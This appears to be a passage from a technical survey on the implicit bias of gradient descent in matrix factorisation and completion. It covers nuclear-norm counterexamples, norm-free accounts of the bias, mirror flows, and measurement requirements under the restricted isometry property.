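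The two criteria sometimes agree. Suppose the three known entries are positive, with a diagonally opposite the missing entry x, and b and c beside it. Rank 1 requires x = bc/a. The same calculation as before shows that the nuclear norm is smallest when x is the smaller of a and bc/a. Minimising the nuclear norm therefore recovers a rank-1 matrix only when the missing entry is no larger than the opposite one. In the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 6), it recovers a missing 1 or 2, but it replaces a missing 3 with 2 and a missing 6 with 1.

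### Random matrices with few known entries

Arora and colleagues compared the two criteria in their recovery experiments on random 100×100 matrices of rank 5 and 10, with full-width factorisations of depth 2, 3 and 4. They increased the number of known entries in steps of 250 and ran three trials for each setting. For the same known entries, they also computed the completion with the smallest nuclear norm, then compared the solutions' nuclear norms, effective ranks and distances from the target.

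Effective rank is needed here because the trained products are not exactly low-rank. *Implicit Bias in Matrix Factorization and its Explicit Realization* (Hou, Sra and Yurtsever, 2025) describes ordinary factorisation as biased towards approximately low-rank solutions, and proposes a constrained model with a diagonal middle factor to obtain truly low-rank ones. Arora and colleagues use the same entropy-based effective rank as Cohen and colleagues. In the 2×2 example, this effective rank is 1.8 at x = 1 and exactly 1 at x = 6.

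With many known entries, every method recovered the target, so all the solutions had the same nuclear norm and effective rank. With few, the factorisations had higher nuclear norms than the minimum but lower effective ranks. Both differences were larger at depth 3 than at depth 2, and depth 4 gave almost the same results as depth 3. The deeper factorisations were also more accurate when entries were scarce. (The paper shows the recovery errors as curves and prints no figures for them.)

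The starting weights may have been too large, which Gunasekar and colleagues had suggested as one reason for the excess nuclear norm in their own experiments. This is a less convincing explanation for a low effective rank, because a larger α can raise the effective rank. It did so in the diagonal example, by leaving an extra unwanted eigenvalue. That example belongs to the commuting case, where training provably minimises the nuclear norm in the limit.

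The comparison between depths is less controlled, because the deeper products also started smaller, but there is other evidence that depth helps. The true rank is often unknown in practice, so the chosen width may be larger than necessary. In a completion experiment in *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks* (2023), depth-3 networks were less prone to overfitting than shallower ones as overparameterisation increased. Shin and Yun (2026) show in *Implicit Bias and Loss of Plasticity in Matrix Completion* that when networks train on a few entries first and on more later, some depth-2 networks fail to reach low rank even with the additional data, while deeper networks avoid this problem.

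Li, Luo and Lyu also tried nuclear-norm minimisation on the 20×20 matrix that greedy low-rank learning recovered from a quarter of its entries. Gradient descent from moderately small weights did not fully recover the matrix, but its error over ten random starts was lower than that of the minimum nuclear-norm solution.

### The 4×4 counterexample

The conjecture of Gunasekar and colleagues concerns the limit α → 0, which no experiment reaches. It also concerns symmetric matrices without negative eigenvalues, so the 2×2 example does not contradict it directly. Li, Luo and Lyu settled the matter with a symmetric 4×4 completion problem in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*. It has three pairs of known entries, with values 1, R and R for some R greater than 1. With R = 100, the problem and the two completions of interest are:

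```
Known entries

  ?    ?    1  100
  ?    ?  100    ?
  1  100    ?    ?
100    ?    ?    ?

Smallest nuclear norm

100    1    1  100
  1  100  100    1
  1  100  100    1
100    1    1  100

Rank 1

  1    100      1    100
100  10000    100  10000
  1    100      1    100
100  10000    100  10000
```

The top right block is another 2×2 problem with one missing entry. Its known entries are 1, 100 and 100, so the missing entry must be 10,000 for the block to have rank 1, but 1 to minimise its nuclear norm. Stacking the two factors of this 2×2 problem into one matrix gives the 4×4 problem.

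The nuclear norm is the trace here, so the first completion must have the smallest possible diagonal sum. To check that it does, let e₁, …, e₄ be the coordinate vectors. Any allowed completion W satisfies

(e₁ − e₄)ᵀW(e₁ − e₄) ≥ 0

which means W₁₁ + W₄₄ ≥ 2W₁₄ = 200. The same argument with e₂ − e₃ gives W₂₂ + W₃₃ ≥ 200, so the trace is at least 400. A completion with a trace of exactly 400 must have identical first and fourth rows and identical second and third rows. Only one matrix fits that description, the one shown above. Its non-zero eigenvalues are 202 and 198, so it has rank 2.

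Gradient flow goes elsewhere. At W = 0, the eigenvalues of −G are 100.5, 99.5, −99.5 and −100.5, and the top eigenvector has the form (p, q, p, q). The first phase of greedy learning starts in this direction, and the symmetry of the problem preserves the form. The product is therefore zzᵀ with z = (p, q, p, q), and its loss is

(p² − 1)² + 2(pq − 100)²

The gradient of this function is zero only at p = q = 0, at p = 1 with q = 100, and at p = −1 with q = −100. The flow stays bounded and lowers the loss as it leaves zero, so it must end at one of the other two points. Both give the rank-1 matrix above, which fits every known entry. Gradient flow on the full 4×4 factor ends at the same matrix in the limit α → 0, by the theorem used for the 2×2 example. Its nuclear norm is 20,002, about fifty times the minimum.

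This problem meets every condition of the conjecture. The conjecture allows any fixed full-rank starting matrix W₀, scaled by α, and every such W₀ has a positive component along the top eigenvector. For each one, the limit exists and fits all the measurements but does not have the smallest nuclear norm, so the conjecture fails here whichever W₀ is chosen.

The observed values do not need fine-tuning either. For any R above 1, the smallest nuclear norm is 4R, and the rank-1 matrix has nuclear norm 2R² + 2, which is larger by 2(R − 1)². The same argument works if the two R values are replaced by unequal positive values whose product exceeds 1. Gunasekar and colleagues' exhaustive search could not have found such a case because it covered only 3×3 matrices.

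### How small the weights would have to be

A large R makes the gap in nuclear norm much larger, but it also makes the limit very hard to reach. At R = 100, the two largest eigenvalues of −G differ by only 1%. In a depth-2 factorisation, the size of the unwanted second eigenvalue is then roughly proportional to α^0.01, so making it ten times smaller would require an α about 10¹⁰⁰ times smaller.

Suppose instead that training starts from 10⁻⁶ times the identity. When the two leading eigenvalues are large enough to fit the entries of 100, the second is still about 80% of the first. Both directions then help to fit the data, and training should end close to the rank-2 matrix with the smallest nuclear norm. An ordinary run at R = 100 would therefore appear to confirm the conjecture, even though this example refutes it.

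R = 2 would make a better experiment. The difference in nuclear norm is then modest, with a minimum of 8 against 10 for the rank-1 matrix, but the unwanted eigenvalue shrinks like α^0.39. Greater depth also helps. At depth 3 and R = 100, the earlier calculation for constant pulls puts the second eigenvalue at about a million times α when the first takes off. Because this eigenvalue is proportional to α, starting from α = 10⁻¹² brings it down to about 10⁻⁶.

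These estimates may help explain why nuclear-norm minimisation fitted many early experiments so well. When two directions have nearly equal pulls, a depth-2 factorisation can remain far from its α → 0 limit at any practical α.

### What remains of the nuclear-norm account

The theorem for commuting measurements and the proofs of recovery under RIP still hold. The theorem does not apply to the 4×4 problem, because some of the known entries share a row or column and their measurements do not commute. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also distinguishes these results from the universal conjecture, which is false.

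The counterexample does not show that training always minimises rank, either. Li, Luo and Lyu conclude that, under the conditions of their theorem, the bias has little to do with norms when a rank-1 matrix can solve the problem. The diagonal example in the previous section shows why such conditions matter, because training ends at a rank-2 matrix even though a rank-1 solution exists. Bai and colleagues also prove that training minimises the nuclear norm for one class of matrix completion problems in which the measurements need not commute.

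The nuclear norm may still affect which low-rank matrix training reaches. The 4×4 problem has infinitely many rank-1 completions zzᵀ, with

z = (t, 100t, 1/t, 100/t)

for any non-zero t. Their trace is 10,001·(t² + 1/t²), which is smallest at t = 1, the completion that gradient flow finds. In this problem training thus selects the smallest nuclear norm among the rank-1 fits, though not among all fits.

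It is unclear how far this pattern extends. Bai and colleagues trained factorisations on a 3×3 matrix with rows (1, 2, ?), (3, 4, ?) and (6, ?, 5). The known 2×2 block has rank 2, so no completion has lower rank, and infinitely many have rank 2. In 100 repetitions, training found a particular rank-2 completion whose nuclear norm was not the smallest possible.

### When lower rank gives the better recovery

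Whether minimising rank or nuclear norm recovers the target better depends on the target. If the true 2×2 matrix has rank 1, the missing entry is 6 and nuclear-norm minimisation is wrong by 5. If the true entry is 1, nuclear-norm minimisation is exact and rank minimisation is wrong by 5. Both cases are consistent with the three known entries.

Even when the target has low rank, training may not recover it unless the data single it out among matrices of the same rank. Bai and colleagues tested this on 100 random 10×10 matrices of rank 1, using 19 known entries, the number of degrees of freedom of such a matrix. The reconstruction error was consistently small for two patterns in which shared rows and columns linked all the known entries. In the 4×4 counterexample, the rank-1 completion with t = 2 has 4 as its top left entry. If that completion is the target, training still fills in 1, which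 gives a different rank-1 matrix that also fits all the data.

Measurement noise can also make the low-rank answer less accurate than the one with the smallest nuclear norm. Suppose a rank-1 matrix has top row (0.1, 1) and bottom row (1, 10), with the 10 missing. If the 0.1 is misread as 0.02, the rank-1 completion gives 50 for the missing entry, an error of 40. Minimising the nuclear norm gives 0.02, an error of about 10. The rank-1 formula divides by the entry diagonally opposite the missing one, so its result grows without bound as that entry approaches zero, and a small error in the entry can have a very large effect.

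## Can any norm describe the bias?

The 4×4 counterexample rules out the nuclear norm, but training might still minimise some other norm. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (Razin and Cohen, 2020) gives a 2×2 completion problem that rules out all norms. For half of all random starts, every norm of the product grows without bound as the loss goes to zero.

Their result also covers quasi-norms, such as the Schatten quasi-norms. A quasi-norm satisfies a weaker triangle inequality, ‖A + B‖ ≤ c(‖A‖ + ‖B‖) for some constant c. In 2019, Arora and colleagues had made the weaker conjecture that for each norm or quasi-norm there is some completion problem on which training fails to minimise it.

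### Fits with determinant −1

The problem has three known entries and one free entry x:

```
x  1
1  0
```

The determinant is x·0 − 1·1 = −1 for every x, so every fit has rank 2. The singular values have product 1 and sum √(x² + 4). As |x| grows, the larger singular value grows and the smaller one shrinks towards zero.

| x | Singular values | Nuclear norm | Effective rank (entropy definition) |
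|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.62, 0.62 | 2.24 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 10.1, 0.099 | 10.2 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 100, 0.010 | 100 | 1.001 |

Minimising a norm keeps x within a bounded interval, because by the triangle inequality any norm of the matrix is at least a constant times |x|, minus another constant. All Schatten norms and quasi-norms are smallest at x = 0, but lowering the effective rank means sending x to plus or minus infinity.

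### Why the free entry must grow

A positive singular value of the product cannot reach zero in finite time if the layers start balanced, by the growth law. The determinant therefore never reaches zero during training, and since it changes continuously, it keeps its initial sign. If it starts positive, it stays positive, even though every fit has determinant −1.

Now let e = √(2ℓ), where ℓ is the loss. Each of the three known entries is wrong by at most e. Once e is below 1, the off-diagonal entries are both at least 1 − e, and a positive determinant requires

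W₁₁W₂₂ > W₁₂W₂₁ ≥ (1 − e)²

Since |W₂₂| is at most e, |W₁₁| must be larger than (1 − e)²/e. At a loss of 0.00005, for example, e is 0.01 and |W₁₁| is larger than 98.

Razin and Cohen's theorem turns this into three bounds that hold throughout training:

- ‖W‖ ≥ a/√ℓ − b for every norm or quasi-norm, with constants a > 0 and b that depend only on the norm.
- The effective rank is at most 1 + 10√ℓ (rounding the constant).
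- The Frobenius distance from W to the nearest matrix of rank at most 1 is at most 3√2·√ℓ.

For the nuclear norm, a is 1/√2 and b is 8. At a loss of 0.00005, the nuclear norm is therefore at least 92, even though a matrix with nuclear norm 2 fits the data perfectly. At the same loss, the effective rank is at most 1.07 and the distance to rank 1 is at most 0.03.

The theorem applies to gradient flow at any depth of 2 or more, with full width, balanced layers and a positive initial determinant. If the entries of a random square matrix are independent and symmetric about zero, with continuous distributions, its determinant is positive with probability 1/2, because flipping the signs of one row flips the sign of the determinant without changing the matrix's distribution. The same holds for a product of independent matrices of this kind. Multiplying the initial product by a smaller α does not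 change the determinant's sign, so a smaller initialisation does not make a positive determinant more likely.

The bounds do not show that the loss goes to zero. Razin and Cohen prove that it does at depth 2 when the product starts at α times the identity, for α up to 1, and rely on experiments for other cases. Even in the proven case, convergence is slow. Late in training from a multiple of the identity, the product is close to zzᵀ, where z = (p, 1/p). This matrix has a loss of 1/(2p⁴) and a free entry of p². A rough calculation at depth 2 gives p² ≈ (6t)^(1/3) at time t, so the free entry takes about 170,000 units of time to reach 100.

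### Experiments and imperfect balance

Razin and Cohen trained networks of depth 2, 3 and 4 on this problem, redrawing each random start until the determinant was positive. They lowered the step size and the initial scale together until further reductions made no visible difference. At all three depths, the free entry grew as the loss fell. The runs followed the same curve at first, then left it at different points. Greater depth, exact balance, smaller steps and a smaller initial scale each kept the runs on the curve for longer, and the largest improvement came from increasing the depth from 2 to 3.

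Imbalance lets a singular value pass through zero, as in the earlier example where one slightly smaller factor let training reach negative eigenvalues. The determinant can then change sign, so the argument no longer applies. Razin and Cohen extend the theorem to slightly unbalanced layers by comparing the weights at each moment with nearby balanced ones. The bounds then hold for a limited time, or until the norm becomes large. As the imbalance ε shrinks, that time grows like a power of 1/ε at depth 3 and above, but only like a power of log(1/ε) at depth 2.

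This agrees qualitatively with the experiments, but the constants, which were not optimised, are far from practical. At depth 2 the extension requires an imbalance below e^(−8×10¹³), which no ordinary random start satisfies, so the evidence for independently drawn layers is experimental.

### Objections and replies

Every fit in Razin and Cohen's example has rank 2, so no fit has lower rank than another, and the product never has rank 1 at any finite time. Razin and Cohen therefore measure closeness to low rank, using effective rank and the distance to rank 1, both of which approach their lowest possible values. This is reasonable, since full-width products that start at full rank never lose rank exactly in any of the problems discussed so far. However, the product in their example has no finite endpoint, and the conjecture of Gunasekar and colleagues concerns only cases where the endpoint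 has a limit that fits the data. The example therefore does not formally refute the conjecture, as Razin and Cohen acknowledge, but the 4×4 counterexample does.

The example also looks contrived, because it depends on an observed zero in one particular place. A second theorem replaces the two 1s by any non-zero values z and z′, and the zero by any value ε. If the initial determinant has the same sign as zz′, then

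‖W‖ ≥ a′|zz′|/(|ε| + √(2ℓ)) − b′

where the constant b′ may depend on the known values. With ε = 0, every norm still diverges. With ε ≠ 0 the bound stays finite, but it can be far above the minimum. Take z = z′ = 1 and ε = 0.01. The determinant of a fit is now 0.01x − 1, so a flow that starts with a positive determinant and reaches zero loss must end with x at 100 or more. The smallest nuclear norm is 2, at x = 0.01. Moving the missing entry off the diagonal only reverses the required sign. The construction also extends to larger matrices, for instance by adding an identity block of known entries.

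However, the perturbed problem no longer excludes all norms at once. The expression

|W₁₁ − 100W₁₂| + |W₁₂| + |W₂₁| + |W₂₂|

is a norm, and among the fits with ε = 0.01 it is smallest at x = 100. To exclude a given norm with finite endpoints, one has to choose ε after seeing the norm. That is enough to prove that no single norm describes training on every completion problem.

The restriction to half of the random starts is more serious for a theory based on rank than for the case against norms. A norm that described the bias would have to do so whether the determinant started positive or negative. But a negative determinant can lead to the opposite outcome. Suppose the product starts at α times the matrix with zeros on the diagonal and 1s off it. By symmetry it remains a multiple of that matrix, and the multiple grows to 1. Training therefore ends at x = 0, the fit with the highest effective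 rank and the smallest value of every Schatten norm. This happens at every depth, however small α is.

Razin and Cohen therefore propose rank minimisation only as "a potentially more useful interpretation". Vardi similarly describes the bias in matrix factorisation as a heuristic for rank minimisation, for which no explicit function is known.

### When an exact potential exists

The function that training minimises need not be a norm. For some models, mirror descent supplies an exact one. In its continuous version, mirror flow, one chooses a convex function h, the potential, and lets its gradient move against the gradient of the loss:

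d∇h(W)/dt = −G

With linear measurements, G is always a combination of the measurement matrices Aᵢ. The total change in ∇h(W) is therefore also such a combination. Let W₀ be the start, W∞ an endpoint that fits the data, and V any other fit. V and W∞ have the same measurements, so

⟨∇h(W∞) − ∇h(W₀), V − W∞⟩ = 0

Because h is convex, this implies that W∞ minimises

h(V) − h(W₀) − ⟨∇h(W₀), V − W₀⟩

over all fits V. This quantity, the Bregman divergence, measures how far V is from the start in the geometry of h. With h equal to half the sum of squares, mirror flow is ordinary gradient flow and the divergence is half the squared distance.

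Gradient flow on a depth-2 diagonal network with shared layers, w = u², is a mirror flow whose potential is a multiple of Σₖ(wₖ log wₖ − wₖ). The earlier formula for the endpoint at a fixed α comes from the corresponding divergence. Depth-2 matrix factorisation reduces to the same case when the measurements commute and the factors are initialised at the identity. Vardi also reports exact formulas for fully connected linear networks with a single output. At depth 2, tiny initial weights lead these networks to the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm, but the product of their layers is a single row, so its rank is already at most 1.

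*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models* (2022) identifies a general class of models with this property, the commuting parametrisations. In these models, following the gradient of one output coordinate and then another leads to the same weights in either order. Gradient flow on the weights is then a mirror flow on the output, with a potential that depends only on the parametrisation and the initial weights. Conversely, every mirror flow corresponds to gradient flow under some commuting parametrisation. The paper also proves a necessary condition for the equivalence, which is slightly weaker than commuting.

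General matrix factorisation lies outside this class. With W = UUᵀ, following the gradient of a measurement ⟨A, W⟩ for some time multiplies U on the left by the exponential of a multiple of A. Take d = 2, and let one measurement reveal the top left entry and the other the sum of the two off-diagonal entries. Following them for suitable lengths of time multiplies U by these two matrices:

```
First measurement      Second measurement

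2  0                   1.25  0.75
0  1                   0.75  1.25
```

If W starts at α times the identity, applying the first measurement and then the second gives a top left entry of 6.81α, while the reverse order gives 8.5α. A mirror flow would end at the same matrix in either order, because ∇h(W) depends only on the total contribution of each measurement. So no potential h can reproduce the factorised flow for every sequence of measurements. This doesn't rule out a formula for the endpoints of ordinary training on a fixed loss, but deriving one would require a different argument.

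### A mirror flow on matrices

One can also define a mirror flow directly on symmetric matrices without negative eigenvalues, using the potential h(W) = trace(W log W − W). Berthier and Pillaud-Vivien (2026), in *Incremental Learning in Mirror Flows*, study it for small starts and compare it with matrix factorisation. Like the factorised flow, it raises the rank step by step. But from a start of α times the identity, its Bregman divergence is, up to a constant,

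log(1/α)·trace(W) + trace(W log W − W)

As α goes to zero, the first term dominates. So if this mirror flow reaches a fit, that fit has the smallest nuclear norm possible, whether or not the measurements commute. On the 4×4 problem with R = 100, it should approach the rank-2 completion with trace 400, whereas the factorised flow approaches the rank-1 completion with trace 20,002.

The two flows also behave differently between rank increases. In the greedy account, the factorised flow settles near a stationary point and stays there. Berthier and Pillaud-Vivien prove that the limiting mirror flow instead minimises the loss over matrices whose columns lie in a subspace, and that this subspace can keep turning. The matrix then changes continuously within each phase and jumps when a new eigenvalue becomes active.

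When W and G commute, the two flows agree after a change of time scale. Otherwise, they differ in how they scale the off-diagonal entries of G in the eigenbasis of W, which turn the eigenvectors of W. For eigenvalues λ₁ and λ₂, the factorised flow multiplies these entries by λ₁ + λ₂, and the mirror flow multiplies them by 2(λ₁ − λ₂)/log(λ₁/λ₂). With eigenvalues of 1 and 10⁻⁶, the multipliers are about 1 and 0.14. As the smaller eigenvalue shrinks, the mirror flow turns the eigenvectors more slowly, and the time this takes grows logarithmically, as do the waits between rank increases.

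Diagonal networks are both mirror flows and special cases of matrix factorisation. Berthier and Pillaud-Vivien conclude that mirror flow is the sharper framework for them, and warn against extrapolating from diagonal networks to matrix factorisation.

### Does training favour large volume?

Cohen and colleagues propose, as described earlier, that training from small weights tends towards regions of large volume. For a 2×2 matrix at depth 2, their formula for the volume density becomes

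2 / (√(σ₁σ₂)·(σ₁ + σ₂))

The density is high when the determinant is close to zero, which favours low rank, and also when the nuclear norm is small. The density could therefore explain why training reaches some matrices rather than others of the same rank, which rank alone cannot explain.

Two of their experiments address this. In the first, they reused the earlier 2×2 problem with known diagonal entries but started a depth-20 network from rank-1 matrices. The product then has rank 1 throughout, and its volume density is proportional to σ^(−2.85), where σ is its only non-zero singular value. The density is highest at the two symmetric completions, where σ is 2.03, and 1,072 runs clustered there. In the second experiment, they trained an infinitely deep network on a 3×3 matrix with three missing entries, whose rank-2 completions form a two-parameter family. Most of the 500 runs clustered near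 a single one of these completions. The estimated volume around a point in that cluster was higher, by up to several orders of magnitude, than around each of 24 randomly chosen rank-2 completions.

Neither experiment separates volume from norm. In the rank-1 case, the largest volume again coincides with the smallest nuclear norm. In the 3×3 case, the missing entries at the cluster point are about 1.1, −0.2 and −1.9, but two of the missing entries in each comparison matrix were drawn from a distribution with standard deviation 10, so most of those matrices had much larger norms. The paper also cautions that other points might have even more volume around them.

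In Razin and Cohen's problem, comparing the volume density at different fits does not predict where training goes. All the fits have determinant −1, so at depth 2 their density is 2/√(x² + 4), which is highest at x = 0. But if the flow starts with a positive determinant, x goes to infinity. The flow cannot reach x = 0 without crossing the singular matrices, where the density is infinite. Volume may still matter along the way.

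Later work measures how many choices of weights produce each matrix. Rotating the hidden layers of a balanced network changes the weights but not their product, and the weights reached this way form a surface of finite volume. In *An entropy formula for the Deep Linear Network* (2025), Menon and Yu compute the logarithm of that volume, which they call the Boltzmann entropy of the product. Contreras, Nahas and Kotwal extend the formula to other number systems in *On the Entropy Formula for Real, Complex, and Quaternionic Deep Linear Networks* (2026). *Entropic Regularization in the Deep Linear Network* (2025) studies when the entropy is concave.

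This entropy does not by itself favour low rank or small norms. For 2×2 matrices at depth 2, it equals a constant plus half the logarithm of the nuclear norm, so more weight settings produce a matrix with a larger nuclear norm. Entropy would directly influence training only if noise moved the weights among these settings. Menon and Yu construct random dynamics of this kind, but gradient flow has no noise.

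## How many measurements are enough

W* has r(2d − r) degrees of freedom, so m cannot be much smaller than this if W* is to be recovered. For depth-2 factorisations and random measurements, the general recovery theorem requires about κ⁶r²d measurements, where κ is the condition number of W* (its largest singular value divided by its smallest non-zero one). Simulations suggest that far fewer are enough, especially at depth 3 and above, where the theory is weakest.

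### Training as if every entry were known

Li, Ma and Zhang (2017), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Over-parameterized Matrix Sensing and Neural Networks with Quadratic Activations*, proved recovery for a symmetric target without negative eigenvalues, using W = UUᵀ with a full d×d matrix U. They compare training on m measurements with training on the whole matrix. If every entry were known, the gradient of the loss at W would be W − W*. With m measurements it is

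G = 𝒜\*𝒜(W − W*), where 𝒜\*𝒜(Z) = Σᵢ ⟨Aᵢ, Z⟩Aᵢ

The restricted isometry property (RIP) makes 𝒜\*𝒜(Z) behave like Z when Z has low rank, though not for every Z, because m is smaller than d². Training on the whole matrix from a small initialisation passes only through matrices of rank about r or less, and for those the gradient from the measurements nearly agrees with the gradient from the whole matrix. Training on m measurements therefore also stays close to low rank, which keeps the two gradients in agreement.

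The small remaining disagreement, E = G − (W − W*), generally has high rank. Gradient descent on the entries of W would add −ηE to W at every step, so W would grow in all directions. In the factorisation, the update is U ← (I − ηG)U, up to a constant in the step size. E multiplies U, so it enlarges a direction only in proportion to its current size, and directions that start tiny stay tiny for a long time. In Li, Ma and Zhang's experiments, gradient descent on the entries recovered the target less well, even with a projection that removed negative eigenvalues.

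Their theorem starts W at α times the identity, scales W* so that its largest eigenvalue is 1, and assumes RIP of order 4r with a constant of at most c/(κ³√r log²d). After about κ·log(d/α)/η steps, the Frobenius error is at most of order (αd)^(1/4)/κ. This bound holds for a number of steps that grows like α^(−1/4), so with a small α there is no need to stop at a precise moment. (The papers on RIP use α for the scale of the factors, which is the square root of the α used here. The exponents in this section are converted.)

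### Three phases of recovery

*Small random initialization is akin to spectral learning* (Stöger and Soltanolkotabi, 2021) extends the result to random Gaussian starts and to any width of at least r. The proof divides training into three phases.

The first phase is the same power iteration that starts greedy low-rank learning, driven by the matrix 𝒜\*𝒜(W*). Because W* has low rank, RIP ensures that 𝒜\*𝒜(W*) is close to W*. This matrix therefore has r large eigenvalues, whose eigenvectors nearly span the column space of W*, and its other eigenvalues are small. As a result, the columns of U turn towards the column space of W*. An older method, spectral initialisation, computes these r eigenvectors explicitly and starts gradient descent from them. Gradient descent from small random weights reaches nearly the same point without that computation. The proof needs a gap only after the r-th eigenvalue,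 whereas the greedy theorem needs one after the first, so the proof also covers targets with equal eigenvalues.

For the second phase, the proof splits U into a signal and an excess. Let the columns of P be an orthonormal basis of the column space of W*, and let the columns of Q be the r right singular vectors of PᵀU with non-zero singular values. The signal is UQQᵀ, which has rank r. The excess is U(I − QQᵀ), whose columns are perpendicular to the column space of W*. While the signal is small, its weakest direction grows at each step by a factor of at least roughly 1 + ησᵣ/4, where σᵣ is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of W*.

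The disagreement E makes the excess grow, and so does any misalignment between the signal and the column space of W*. The paper's inequalities give a rough estimate of how small both must be. Let q be the largest singular value of E. Each step multiplies the misalignment by about 1 − ησᵣ/4 and adds at most a multiple of ηq, so the misalignment settles at order q/σᵣ. This misalignment makes the excess grow at a rate of order ‖W*‖·q/σᵣ, or κq, where ‖W*‖ is the largest singular value of W*. The signal outgrows the excess if κq is well below σᵣ.

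RIP with constant δ bounds q by a multiple of √r·δ·‖W*‖. The √r appears because RIP controls the Frobenius norm, which for a rank-r matrix can be √r times the largest singular value. Substituting this bound shows that κ²√r·δ must be small. The theorem's condition has this form, requiring RIP of order 2r + 1 with δ at most c/(κ²√r).

The third phase begins once the weakest signal direction contributes about a tenth of its final value to W. The error in the signal then shrinks by a constant factor per step until it reaches a level set by the excess. At the end of this phase, the error is of order α^(21/32) for a fixed target and width. Reaching this error takes a number of steps proportional to log(1/α), so using a smaller α to lower the error adds few steps.

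Stöger and Soltanolkotabi's experiments used d = 200, r = 5 and 10,000 Gaussian measurements. This is about ten times the 990 degrees of freedom of a symmetric matrix of that size and rank, and about half its 20,100 independent entries. With 180 columns in U and a factor scale of 0.001, the training loss and the recovery error both fell rapidly at first. With a factor scale of 0.5, the training loss reached machine precision but the recovery error barely changed. Increasing the number of columns from 5 to 10 reduced the steps needed in the first phase, because more random columns cover the target's column space better. Adding further columns made little difference.

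The starting scale the theorem requires is much less practical. For a random start at full width, the largest allowed α contains the factor (2κ)^(−12κ), which is 10⁻⁶⁰ at κ = 5. If W starts at α times the identity instead, α need only be polynomially small in κ and d.

### Two separate factors

A general matrix needs two different factors, W = W₂W₁, which must stay roughly balanced, meaning that W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ stays small. Gradient flow conserves this difference, but finite steps do not. Soltanolkotabi, Stöger and Xie (2023), in *Implicit Balancing and Regularization*, found that with few measurements the difference grew early in training, then levelled off at a value that was still small but orders of magnitude larger than when every entry was known. Much of their proof bounds this difference, and they show that it is even smaller in the excess directions.

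Their theorem covers any target of rank r, any width of at least r, and independent Gaussian starting weights. It assumes RIP of order 2r + 1 with constant

δ ≤ c/(κ³√r)

and small enough α and η. With high probability, after a number of steps of order log(1/α)/(ησᵣ), gradient descent reaches a matrix with

‖W − W*‖ / ‖W*‖ ≤ C·(α/‖W*‖)^(3/10)

where the norms are largest singular values. The paper states the rate as α^(3/5) because its α is the scale of each factor. Making the initial product a thousand times smaller improves the bound by a factor of about 8.

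Gaussian measurements satisfy RIP of order r with constant δ once their number m exceeds a constant times rd/δ². Substituting δ = c/(κ³√r) turns this into a constant times κ⁶r²d. This count does not depend on the width of the factorisation, so a factorisation wide enough to represent a matrix of any rank needs no more measurements than one of width r.

### The gap between the theorems and the degrees of freedom

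A factorisation trained from small weights has a weaker guarantee than nuclear-norm minimisation, for which a constant bound on δ is enough.

| Method | Required bound on δ | Gaussian measurements, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-norm minimisation | constant | rd |
| Symmetric factorisation, full width, identity start | c/(κ³√r log²d) | κ⁶r²d, times powers of log d |
| Symmetric factorisation, any width, small random start | c/(κ²√r) | κ⁴r²d |
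| Two factors, any width, small random start | c/(κ³√r) | κ⁶r²d |

For d = 100 and r = 5, the matrix has 975 degrees of freedom. If the unknown constant were 1, the theorem for two factors would require 2,500 measurements at κ = 1 and 160,000 at κ = 2, which is sixteen times the number of entries in the matrix. With κ = 2 and r = 5, the required number is below d² only when d exceeds 1,600. The theorem therefore describes how the requirement grows with d, but it gives little information about matrices of the size used in most experiments.

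These conditions are sufficient but may be stricter than necessary. Li, Ma and Zhang conjecture that a constant bound on δ is enough. Stöger and Soltanolkotabi cite numerical evidence that the number of measurements needed is linear in r, and in 2022 they called the best dependence on r a major open problem.

Better starting points can remove the extra factor of r. *Exploiting the structure effectively and efficiently in low rank matrix recovery* (2018) describes a refined spectral start from which gradient descent on the factors needs only a constant RIP bound. The refinement takes about log(√r·κ) rounds of iterative hard thresholding, which repeatedly cuts the matrix back to rank r. Dominik Stöger and Yizhe Zhu proved in 2024 that a number of measurements linear in r is enough with an ordinary spectral start, for symmetric targets and Gaussian measurements. Both methods take the rank as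 an input, so these results do not explain why training finds a low rank that nobody specified.

Liu, Han and colleagues (2025) change the algorithm in *Efficient Over-parameterized Matrix Sensing from Noisy Measurements via Alternating Preconditioned Gradient Descent*. They update the two factors in turn and rescale each gradient to compensate for small singular values in the other factor. Starting from random weights of any size, their method needs about d(k + r) measurements regardless of κ, where k is the width. At full width this exceeds d², so the guarantee covers only modest excess width.

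*Implicit Regularization of Infinitesimally-perturbed Gradient Descent Toward Low-dimensional Solutions* (Ma, Liang and Fattahi, 2025) studies a method closer to ordinary training, gradient descent with tiny random perturbations that help it leave saddles. Perturbations of the usual size also help it leave, but they make the excess directions grow. On a 20×20 target of rank 3, the usual method converged with 3 columns but ended at too high a rank with 4. Ma and colleagues prove that a much smaller perturbation delays the escape only slightly, and they describe the resulting number of measurements as near-optimal. In their simulations, a perturbation of 10⁻¹⁵, about the size of a computer's rounding errors, was enough.

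Chou and colleagues wrote in their August 2026 survey that it was unclear whether the κ factors and the r² are necessary for unmodified gradient descent from small random weights.

### Learning one rank at a time under RIP

Stöger and Soltanolkotabi treat the r signal directions as a group, and the weakest direction determines how long each phase lasts. Jikai Jin and colleagues instead follow the target's components as training recovers them one by one.

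RIP makes the later phases tractable because it keeps them similar to training on the whole matrix. Suppose W has come close to Wₖ, the best rank-k approximation of W*. The remainder W* − Wₖ has low rank, so by RIP −G ≈ 𝒜\*𝒜(W* − Wₖ) is close to that remainder. The top eigenvector of −G is therefore close to the next eigenvector of W*, provided the next eigenvalue is well separated from those after it.

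### Noise and excess width

Suppose that each measurement contains an independent random error of standard deviation ν, and that the entries of the measurement matrices have variance 1. A wide factorisation can then fit the errors as well as the signal. After division by m, the errors add to the gradient a random matrix whose largest singular value is of order ν√(d/m). Excess directions can grow at about this rate, while the weakest signal direction grows at rate σᵣ. If ν√(d/m) is well below σᵣ, the signal finishes growing long before the excess directions become large, and one can stop training in between.

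The guaranteed error also depends less on width when the initial weights are small. Liu and colleagues cite a result that gradient descent from small weights reaches a squared Frobenius error of order ν²κ²rd/m, whatever the width k. Most other guarantees are of order ν²kd·log d/m. For d = 100 and r = 5, replacing r with a full width of k = 100 makes the error bound 20 times larger, before counting the logarithm. The factor κ² can cancel this advantage when the target's singular values are very unequal.

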